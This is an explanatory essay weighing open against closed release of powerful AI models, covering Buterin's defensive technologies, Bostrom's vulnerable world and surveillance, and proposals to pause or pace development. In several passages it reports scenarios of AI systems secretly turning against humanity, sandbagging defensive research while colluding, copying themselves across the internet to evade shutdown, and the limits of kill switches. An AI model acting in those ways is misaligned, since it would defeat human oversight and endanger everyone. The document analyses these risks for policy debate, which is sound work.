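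The critic argued that no single country could impose this on the others, even if it had the technical means. It would also have to be ready before open models became dangerous. Leading models were already showing early signs that they could help with biological weapons, while the army of superintelligences was "nowhere to be found". The critic still did not want open models to disappear, because they are one of the few checks on the power of the leading companies.

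Kokotajlo and the critic disagree partly about how much a lead helps. Kokotajlo expects AI to speed up AI research so much that even a lead of some months might be enough to contain weaker systems. The critic's objection is strongest for the period before that speedup. In late 2026, open models can carry out cyberattacks and may soon give serious help with viruses, but no closed system can find every terrorist who uses them.

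The plan also depends on the stronger systems being aligned, meaning they pursue the goals their makers intended. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander writes that if closed AIs are aligned and open ones are dangerous, the closed ones will have about six months to warn people and prepare, and the balance will favour defence even after that. He adds that nobody currently knows how to align AI. In September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the need for defensive systems the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models, but also warned against letting this become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

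Even if containment works, whoever runs the surveillance would have both the strongest AI and detailed knowledge of everyone else's activities, which is close to what a small group would need to seize power.

### Vitalik Buterin's case for spreading defences

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would rather make attacks fail than hunt for every attacker. He calls his approach d/acc, which according to Big Think stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". This means speeding up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, listed open-source vaccines and growing interest in clean indoor air among the signs of progress.

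Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, argued that Kokotajlo's scenario is inconsistent because the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay about where they are. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

Buterin expects defenders to win eventually in software as well. If everyone has excellent tools for finding flaws, developers will run them before publishing a program, and attackers will find few flaws left in the parts that matter. That outcome is at the far end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve. Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most security experts, and part of his evidence is a survey of past bug rates that he had ChatGPT compile. To protect people from manipulation by AI, he wants everyone to have a loyal assistant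 on their own device that warns them of scams and false claims. Open models make this easier, since a company can't change or withdraw a model that runs on a user's own phone.

#### How far physical defences could slow an epidemic

Buterin estimates that better air quality could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, promptly telling infected people to stay home by a factor of 3, and strengthening the immune system in the airways by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would cut the spread by a factor of 18. Without immunity or other protection, one person with measles infects about 15 others on average. The measures would lower that average to about 0.83, and an outbreak dies out when it is below 1.

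This works only if the measures cover nearly everyone. Suppose each measure applies to a random share c of the contacts between people. A measure that divides the spread by m where it applies leaves a fraction 1 − c + c/m of the total spread. Multiplying these fractions for the three measures gives the results below, including those for a virus that spreads about as well as the original COVID-19 virus.

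| Share of contacts covered by each measure | Spread divided by | New infections per case, measles | New infections per case, virus starting at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 11 | 1.4 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 5.2 | 1.04 |

At 50% coverage, even the milder virus keeps spreading slowly. At 90%, the milder virus dies out quickly, but measles does not. An attacker who could design a virus would presumably aim for one that spreads well. Still, these defences have a large advantage over vaccines, because they work against airborne viruses that nobody has seen before.

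Air filters also work whether or not developers publish their models. They need money, factories and installers, which publishing a model's weights doesn't provide. Buterin's plan would make open release much safer once the filters were in place, but until then it gives little reason to publish a model that can design viruses.

#### Kokotajlo's objections

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that hostility to open source had become riskier and that building a single dominant AI was not the only way forward. But he disagreed about how far protection can replace policing. He pointed out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't give everyone body armour.

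He also doubted that the second-strongest AI could save anyone. In his scenario, the leading companies merge with their competitors or crush them, and all the strongest systems have secretly turned against humanity. He thought an aligned AI six months behind would probably lose. He would feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of each other, but at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expected the extra work of aligning it to take more than three months.

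Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, thought a six-month gap might be acceptable, because building large amounts of physical infrastructure takes years. The acceptable gap may depend on the attack. An AI that needs three years to build an army of robots gives a rival six months behind plenty of time to respond, but an AI that can hack every power grid in a week does not.

The AI researcher Abram Demski argued that AIs would develop the defensive technology themselves, so if the best ones were working together against humanity, they could do a poor job on whatever might stop them. Davidson suggested asking human experts for their own list of the 50 most promising defences and checking whether the AI had missed any. Kokotajlo replied that people disagree so much about priorities that an AI could neglect the important projects without arousing suspicion.

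Open weights would help a little, because people outside the leading companies could work on defences with models they had examined and retrained, though these models would be weaker. Buterin calls his own arguments speculative and thinks slowing down superhuman AI would still be good. He also says that openness alone doesn't make it good to speed up progress in the most advanced AI.

### Where holders restrain one another and where one attacker is enough

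The effects of wide access depend on the field, mainly because fields differ in how much one defender can help everyone else and how much damage one successful attack can cause.

| Field | What defenders have to do | Effect of giving everyone the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown software flaws | Find each flaw once and repair it | May help attackers at first and defenders later |
| Known software flaws | Get every organisation to install the repair | Helps attackers wherever people are slow to update |
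| Epidemics | Protect nearly everyone | Helps attackers until physical defences are in place |
| Seizure of power | Keep the plotter's opponents strong | Helps opponents, unless the plotter has far more computing power |
| Loss of control | Stop or contain the system before it spreads | Adds defenders, but also people who run it carelessly |

People and organizations with the same models restrain one another best when they can see what the others are doing and can survive a first attack. For example, each capable opponent with the same models adds to the resistance a would-be dictator faces. The same is partly true of hacking, because a company that survives an attack can share what it learned, and its supplier can repair the flaw for everyone.

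If someone wants to start an epidemic and doesn't care about surviving it, a million well-meaning people with the same model can help detect the virus sooner and design a vaccine, but they can't make the first release of the virus fail. They may reduce deaths considerably, but not if the virus spreads faster than governments can protect people.

A system that nobody controls could resemble either case. If it needs years to gain enough power to be dangerous, many independent holders have a good chance of noticing and resisting it. If it can copy itself across the internet and hide, one careless holder is enough to let it loose, and the others may not find out until it has spread.

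## Why both options look bad for sufficiently powerful systems

If one careless person can let loose a system that nobody controls and cause irreparable damage, it seems to matter little whether a million people hold the weights or one company does. Some people who fear the most powerful future systems therefore object to both open and closed release.

### The argument in four premises

The argument against both choices has four premises:

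1. Someone builds a system that could cause irreversible catastrophe, through one holder's misuse or through loss of control.
2. If the weights are public, at least one holder will misuse the system or lose control of it.
3. If one developer keeps the weights, that developer will in time misuse the system, lose control of it or lose possession of it.
4. Once the harm has begun, no defence stops it.

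If all four premises are true, both choices end in catastrophe. Nobody can be sure of any of them, but the argument still matters if they are only plausible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that someone builds such a system and a 50% chance that no defence against it works. If both happen, open release leads to disaster 90% of the time and closed release 30% of the time. The overall risk is then 22.5% under open release (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9) and 7.5% under closed release. Most people would consider either figure far too high for an irreversible catastrophe. Still, the risk in this example is three times as high under open release, so both options can be unacceptable without being equally bad.

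#### Whether anyone will build such a system

Nobody has shown that an existing model fits the first premise. Software can't do physical work by itself, so carrying out a plan to kill billions of people still requires laboratories, factories or many robots.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect later systems to overcome such obstacles. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. An article in Lawfare gives reasons to think companies could build it: they could use AI to automate AI research, and no law of physics keeps machines less intelligent than people. Progress has also been fast. Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) says that people were dealing with chatbots in 2024 and that AI was proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

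AI's success in mathematics is weak evidence of how quickly it could act in the physical world, because proving a theorem doesn't require laboratory work. But the premise only requires that someone eventually builds such a system, and several companies are trying.

#### Many holders for a year or one holder for decades

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave an early version of the second premise in an email that Willison (2024) quotes. He argued that if AI improved very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal.

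A catastrophe may be likely even if only a few dozen companies and governments can run a system that could threaten everyone. The number may be that small if the system needs a large data centre, and most of these holders have a lot to lose. But if 50 holders each have a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%.

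The same calculation works for the third premise, with years in place of holders. A single developer with a 2% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe has a 64% chance of causing one within 50 years. At any fixed yearly risk, however small, a catastrophe becomes almost certain if the developer runs the system for long enough.

But a single developer's yearly risk may fall as it learns from near misses, improves its security and studies the system. If that risk starts at 2% and falls by a tenth each year, the total over all future years is only about 18%. Fifty holders with a combined risk of 64% in the first year have little time to learn from one another's mistakes. A single developer can also switch the system off for good, though someone else may build another.

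The history of nuclear weapons gives both sides some support. Only the United States had them from 1945 to 1949. Alexander noted in 2015 that it destroyed two cities but otherwise mostly failed to use its advantage, and that the world was still in fairly good shape after other countries got the bomb. But the monopoly was short. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), mentions that spies helped the Soviet Union build its bomb within four years, and that without them it would have needed only another year or two. Nuclear weapons also have no plans of their own, so this history can't show whether a developer would keep control of a superintelligence.

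#### Whether a defence could come in time

People who expect air filters, fast vaccines or friendly AI systems to protect the world reject the fourth premise. Bostrom agrees that a dangerous period can end once protection becomes affordable. He recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so the protection comes first or soon after. But he also thinks attack may keep its advantage for some technologies, however far science advances.

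Defences developed later may also leave old models as dangerous as before. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, expects people in 2035 to get around the safeguards on today's best models, or on open equivalents, with little effort. Help with a biological weapon might be just as deadly then, but only if the world is no better protected. It might be better protected, since it would have had nine years to prepare.

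The premise is more convincing for loss of control. A virus doesn't plan ways around a fixed defence such as a filter, but a superintelligent system could look for ways around every defence. Only another system of similar strength might stop it, and people would need to be able to trust that system.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's paper is the best-known version of the argument that some technologies are too dangerous both to share and to keep secret. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

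#### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

In 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines that Szilard also discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

Szilard would want to keep this secret, but other physicists would probably discover it too. To persuade them to stop publishing, he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. Even if he convinced the US government to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, students would wonder why, and some would work it out. Someone who opposed the ban might publish the method, a careless employee might reveal it, and scientists abroad would find it on their own.

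Once the method for making nuclear weapons was public, governments could seize batteries and ban glass, but they would never find every piece. Some people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom or to see what happened. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities, police raid homes, and anyone caught with the forbidden materials may be executed on the spot. In the worse version, law and order collapse and armed groups fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

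Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom considers this luck, because nobody knew it in advance.

#### The hypothesis

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have very varied motives. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of global output that lasts over a decade.

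A more damaging attack can threaten civilization even if it is harder to carry out. Bostrom compares two weapons that a team of five semi-skilled people could make in a year. If the weapon were a small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if it were a disease that kills billions after a single release, civilization would probably last only a few years.

Persuading or treating some of the would-be attackers would help little. Bostrom estimates that halving their number might cut this kind of risk by only 5 to 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to cause devastation. For example, suppose one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, belongs to the apocalyptic residual. Suppose also that the number of attackers needed is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on). Halving the group to 4,000 makes no difference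 if one attacker is enough. Overall, halving removes only 0.3 of the 3.9 tenfold steps from 1 to 8,000, so the risk falls by about 8%.

#### When powerful actors have a reason to take the risk

The easy bomb resembles an open release, but Bostrom also describes dangers that arise when only a few powerful actors have a technology. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Calculations showed that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. Scientists later predicted that a 1954 test would yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom thinks it lucky that they made their mistake in this calculation and not in the one about the atmosphere.

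He then supposes that the wartime scientists had found a 1% chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. A closed developer that distrusts its rivals faces a similar choice, and can take a risk it knows about even while wishing that everyone would wait.

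#### The surveillance remedy

Bostrom considers two ways out of the semi-anarchic condition: extremely effective policing within countries, and a global authority that can make states cooperate. His example of the first is a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI checks the recordings as they come in and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can speak to the wearer or send a drone or the police. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

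Governments would probably have to build such a system in advance. Bostrom thinks there could be only hours or days between a dangerous discovery and the first attack, but the system would take years to build. Governments could leave it mostly switched off until they needed it, but even an idle system would make oppression easier.

A system that watches everyone for would-be attackers would also have to make very few mistakes. Suppose it watches 8 billion people, catches all 8,000 would-be attackers and flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every attacker. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. To stay within that ratio, the system could flag at most one innocent person in ten thousand.

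Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. He says the danger from technology is one reason in favour of surveillance, and that people should weigh it against the others. He doesn't say that the benefits of surveillance outweigh its dangers.

#### Objections to the hypothesis

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, that he had never seen data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage. He cited the writer Kevin Kelly, who argued in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than 2,000 years ago. He also cited Anders Sandberg, who found that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles are about equally lethal for their cost, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams.

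One of Hanson's readers pointed out that a thief doesn't pay what a weapon cost to build. Similarly, someone who downloads a model doesn't pay what it cost to train, and a capable model may also replace part of the support team. Past trends are therefore weak evidence about AI, although they show that people have often feared a change that had not yet come.

Hanson also warned against basing policy on extreme cases, because people can cite equally unlikely disasters for and against more government power, and these are hard to compare. He thought Bostrom should have looked for new dangers in strong government as well as new benefits. In *on the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum rejects worldwide surveillance for now, partly because it would make a permanent totalitarian state more likely.

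In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković fears that surveillance could create some of the people it is supposed to catch. Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković suggests that totalitarian rule radicalizes a significant part of the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilization if they could. If surveillance stopped 90% of attacks but tripled the number of people attempting them, 30 attacks would get through for every 100 attempted before, compared with 10 if the number of attackers had stayed the same. The evidence comes from fiction, so the size of the effect is unknown.

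Ćirković would rather researchers study the urn of possible technologies before drawing from it. They could map which technologies lead to which others, find the dangerous ones and decide which to avoid. This may be hard with AI, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, but they can still avoid training certain kinds of system.

### Three ways the outcomes come to resemble each other

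#### An uncontrollable system does the same damage

Lawfare quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as writing that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes their view that loss of control is the default outcome. If they are right, neither the builder's intentions nor the release policy matters once the system is running.

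How similar this makes the two choices depends on the chance that nobody can control the system. Suppose that, if control is possible, a careful closed developer still fails 5% of the time, and under open release some careless holder always fails.

| Chance that nobody can control the system | Loss of control under closed release | Loss of control under open release |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 100% |
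| 50% | 52.5% | 100% |
| 95% | 95.3% | 100% |

Closed release prevents most of the disasters in the first row but makes little difference in the last. So someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence has little reason to care about release policy and strong reason to prevent anyone from building the system. But someone who thinks careful people could control the system has good reason to care who gets it.

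#### A leak turns closed release into open release

Thieves can turn a closed release into an open one by posting the weights online. Preventing theft isn't enough, because rival developers reach a closed model's abilities by training their own models. Similarly, in Bostrom's version of nuclear history, foreign scientists rediscover the secret even if nobody leaks it.

A single theft can change the situation, even if the model never reaches millions of people. If a closed developer's only rival steals its system, both will have it, and because they distrust each other, each may skip safety checks to stay ahead.

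#### A disaster turns open release into closed release

Open release can also lead to closed control. After an attack with an open model, or even a serious scare, governments might ban new releases and allow only a few approved companies to run strong systems. To deal with the copies already in circulation, police might have to search private servers and monitor what people compute. Finding every copy would be about as hard as finding every piece of glass in Bostrom's story.

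The critic of *AI 2027* similarly argued in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* that nobody has proposed a plan for the growing dangers of open models other than something like global surveillance. Closed release could also lead to surveillance, because its benefit lasts only until somebody else builds an equally dangerous system.

The two options would still require different amounts of surveillance. If no one has published the weights, inspectors can concentrate on the large data centres where companies train and run the strongest systems. Once the weights are public, inspectors also have to look for anyone with enough hardware to run a copy. As a result, people may eventually have less freedom under open release, even if they have more at first.

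### Where the outcomes still differ

#### One point of failure or many

Some disasters happen if any holder is dangerous, since one may be enough to release a deadly virus or lose control of a system. Others happen only if all holders are dangerous. For example, a seizure of power through exclusive access fails if at least one other holder of similar strength resists it. The table shows how these two dangers change with the number of holders if each holder independently has a 10% chance of being dangerous.

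| Holders | Chance that at least one is dangerous | Chance that all are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |

Going from one holder to three removes almost all of the second danger. Adding seven more reduces it only slightly further and greatly increases the first. If both dangers matter, the best number might be small but greater than one. However, real holders are less independent than this assumes, since the same government, for example, may have power over all three.

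Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of chip production across democratic countries. It also recommends keeping the strongest AI available to many parties within and between those countries, which can be done without open weights.

#### The chance to stop

A closed developer can switch off a system that starts to behave dangerously, if the developer notices in time and the system hasn't escaped. The AI Kill Switch Act, which US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the summer of 2026, would require large AI companies to be able to do this in a crisis or on request.

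Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, supports the bill but thinks it has limits. The maximum fine is around $20 million a day, which a large company could afford if obeying meant taking its main product offline, so a court order would matter more. The bill exempts open weights, which can't have a kill switch. The models that are hardest to stop therefore face fewer requirements, though requiring a kill switch for them would amount to a ban.

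An off switch is also useful only if someone is willing to use it. If a dictator relied on the system to stay in power, the only people who could switch it off would be those with the most reason to keep it running.

### Whether tyranny is the lesser evil

The worst outcome of open release may be human extinction, while the one people associate with closed release is permanent rule by whoever holds the system. In 2015, Alexander considered extinction far worse.

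To make the point, he invented a story in which the elites of the 1920s worry that the first country with an atomic bomb will rule the world forever. They find a kind of bomb that needs no uranium and send every household instructions for making it from Model T parts. This prevents a monopoly, but it also gives everyone a way to kill everyone else. A bomb built slightly wrong destroys half the world, and within a week the whole world has been destroyed.

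Alexander preferred constitutional government to rule by a company, but he doubted that the head of Google would be worse than many existing rulers, especially with a superintelligence to help and plenty for everyone. He even thought it would be good news if anyone could control the first superintelligence at all. Unlike extinction, tyranny also leaves survivors who can hope to end it.

That last point fails if the tyranny never ends. Dictators have lost power because they died, lost wars or lost the support of their soldiers, and obedient AI could remove some of these causes. Bostrom warns that a harmful ideology or interest group that captured a world government might prevent people from ever trying anything better. He also counts the permanent ruin of humanity's future as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction. A regime that kept billions of people in misery for millions of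 years could be worse than extinction.

A small yearly chance of escape makes a large difference. If a tyranny has a 1% chance of ending each year, it has a 95% chance of ending within 300 years. Those centuries would be horrible, but a long future could follow. With a yearly chance of one in a million, the regime would probably last hundreds of thousands of years.

The choice also isn't between certain extinction and certain tyranny. A tyrant may lose control of the system, and open release may bring harsh surveillance after a disaster. Let E be the chance of extinction and T the chance of lasting tyranny, and let b say how bad tyranny is if extinction counts as 1. Closed release is better if

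E(closed) + b × T(closed) < E(open) + b × T(open)

For example, suppose that extinction has a 15% chance under open release and 5% under closed release, while tyranny has a 5% chance under open release and 20% under closed release. Closed release is then better if tyranny is less than about two-thirds as bad as extinction (b < 10/15). If the chance of extinction under open release were only 8%, closed release would be better only if tyranny were less than a fifth as bad as extinction (b < 0.2).

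Alexander's conclusion depends on tyranny being much less bad than extinction, and on open release making extinction much more likely. The first is plausible if people can eventually end the tyranny. In his story, open release made extinction certain, but if nobody can control the system, closed release could lead to extinction too. Closed release would then risk tyranny without making people much safer.

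### Alternatives to publishing or keeping such a system

Both release choices assume that someone has built the system. If nobody does, the first premise is false and the choice never arises.

#### Not building it

Bostrom thinks halting all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, but he supports avoiding particularly dangerous work. His example is enriching uranium with lasers, which could make bombs easier to produce and would at best make nuclear energy slightly cheaper.

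*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 24 November 2026) argues that governments should stop closed developers at the frontier first. Its main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever more capable AI until nobody can contain it. Today's open models can't do this, danielms writes, because they aren't intelligent enough and can't work on their own for long enough, and smaller laboratories lack the computing power. The best internal models are far ahead in AI research, and the gap is probably growing. Because companies won't stop on their own, danielms wants an outside authority to make them and points to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

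danielms works for a company that serves open models and says so. The argument still fits the evidence of 2026, since the largest known accident involved mostly copies of an unreleased OpenAI model. It is also right that stopping frontier development doesn't require a ban on today's open models.

If closed developers paused and open ones did not, however, open models would catch up with the frontier, perhaps within half a year based on the lag measured so far, and could then pass it. A halt would eventually have to cover every developer that could train such a system. This would be easier than monitoring everyone who has a copy of an open model, because training the strongest systems takes enormous data centres.

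Public opinion might support a slowdown. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. But josefely argues that a slowdown by only one country would not work, and surveys ways for the US and China to check on each other.

#### Whether one company should stop alone

In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) describes a mathematical model of racing companies in which the outcome depends on trust. With little trust, the companies always race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race until disaster, and with a lot of trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to keep racing. An agreement to stop can be self-enforcing if companies can quickly detect that a rival has started again.

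A simpler, invented example shows why trust matters. Suppose it is worth 10 to a company if both it and its rival stop, and 0 if it stops but the rival doesn't. Racing is worth 4 whatever the rival does, because of the profits the company would make before a disaster. It should therefore stop only if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the rival will stop too.

People disagree about whether one company should build powerful AI first. Buterin describes a recent essay in which Scott Alexander opposed worried employees quitting and warning the public. Alexander wanted to keep open a plan in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI as early as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals overtake them. Buterin replied that this is in practice the same as openly wanting one's own side to dominate, since both groups assume they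 are the good ones and should therefore get there first. He has only medium confidence in his own view.

The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defends a more limited pause in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). One company would stop its research on making models more capable and move the staff to safety work and products, then resume the research if other companies did not follow. The company could define the pause for itself, which is easier than agreeing on every detail with rivals beforehand. It would lose some of its lead but show that it is willing to stop, which a promise alone can't show.

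#### Limits on capability

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, says that safe development needs progress in safety, the ability to judge how risky a development is, and the ability to hold back, which he calls "capability restraint". Restraint matters most when the other two fall behind.

OpenAI proposed limits of this kind on 30 November 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. For a system that could cause irreversible catastrophe, such a rule would probably exclude open release, because most safeguards fail once a model is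 released openly.

OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next token a probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity is 8, and lower perplexity means better predictions. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Using it as the yardstick would also push developers toward reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. In OpenAI's own experiment, for example, reinforcement learning made gpt-oss better at dangerous biology.

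On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. In its reaction to the essay, the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One company's delay matters little if the others continue, although it might make an agreement easier.

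Amodei also said that Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable models. This is a mild version of an idea from the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026). Howard argued in June that a company that has the best model and wants AI to slow down should make sure it can't use that model for frontier research. Others could still use it, so the leader would not pull further ahead. Howard himself doesn't want a slowdown and would rather open up such research to everyone. His rule would reduce the leader's advantage but could also help every rival catch up.

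#### Changing what developers must publish

Some developers already combine the two choices by keeping their strongest models closed and publishing weaker ones. Meta, for example, delayed its largest open model and suggested it might keep future "superintelligence" models behind paywalls. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* describes this combination as an unspoken consensus and argues against it. For sufficiently powerful systems, the compromise works only if the open models never reach a dangerous level of capability. If they follow the frontier at a fixed distance, they will eventually reach it.

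*An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) proposes almost the reverse, a law requiring open weights for every model a company offers to the public. Gold wrote it after Amodei's September essay, his first on pacing, which committed Anthropic to outside evaluators working inside the company and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. Gold thinks the law would slow development, presumably because companies would find it harder to earn back the cost of training.

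But the law would exempt internal models. A company could keep its most dangerous system for itself, with all the risks of closed release, and publish a slightly weaker one that might still be dangerous once many people had it. Even if development slowed, defenders would have no time to prepare before the public got each new capability.

#### Mandatory tests

The software developer Xe Iaso rejected Anthropic's proposal for mandatory safety tests as a disguised ban on open models (*Anthropic posted cringe on main*, 2026).

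Iaso may be right about the strongest models, which could not pass the tests if testers retrained them as an attacker would. But failing would reveal a real danger, and a rule that excused open models because they can't meet it would leave that danger in place. Mowshowitz makes the same point about the FRONTIER Act, a US bill on the risks of leading models. No law can both let anyone publish any open model and prevent catastrophic misuse of those models.

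Altman said in Washington that he was open to mandatory tests before deployment, but that getting the right version mattered a lot. The Hugging Face attack showed that a test just before public release can come too late. An independent body would have to test models during training and before wide internal use, and be able to order the developer to stop, to reduce the danger of both open and closed release.
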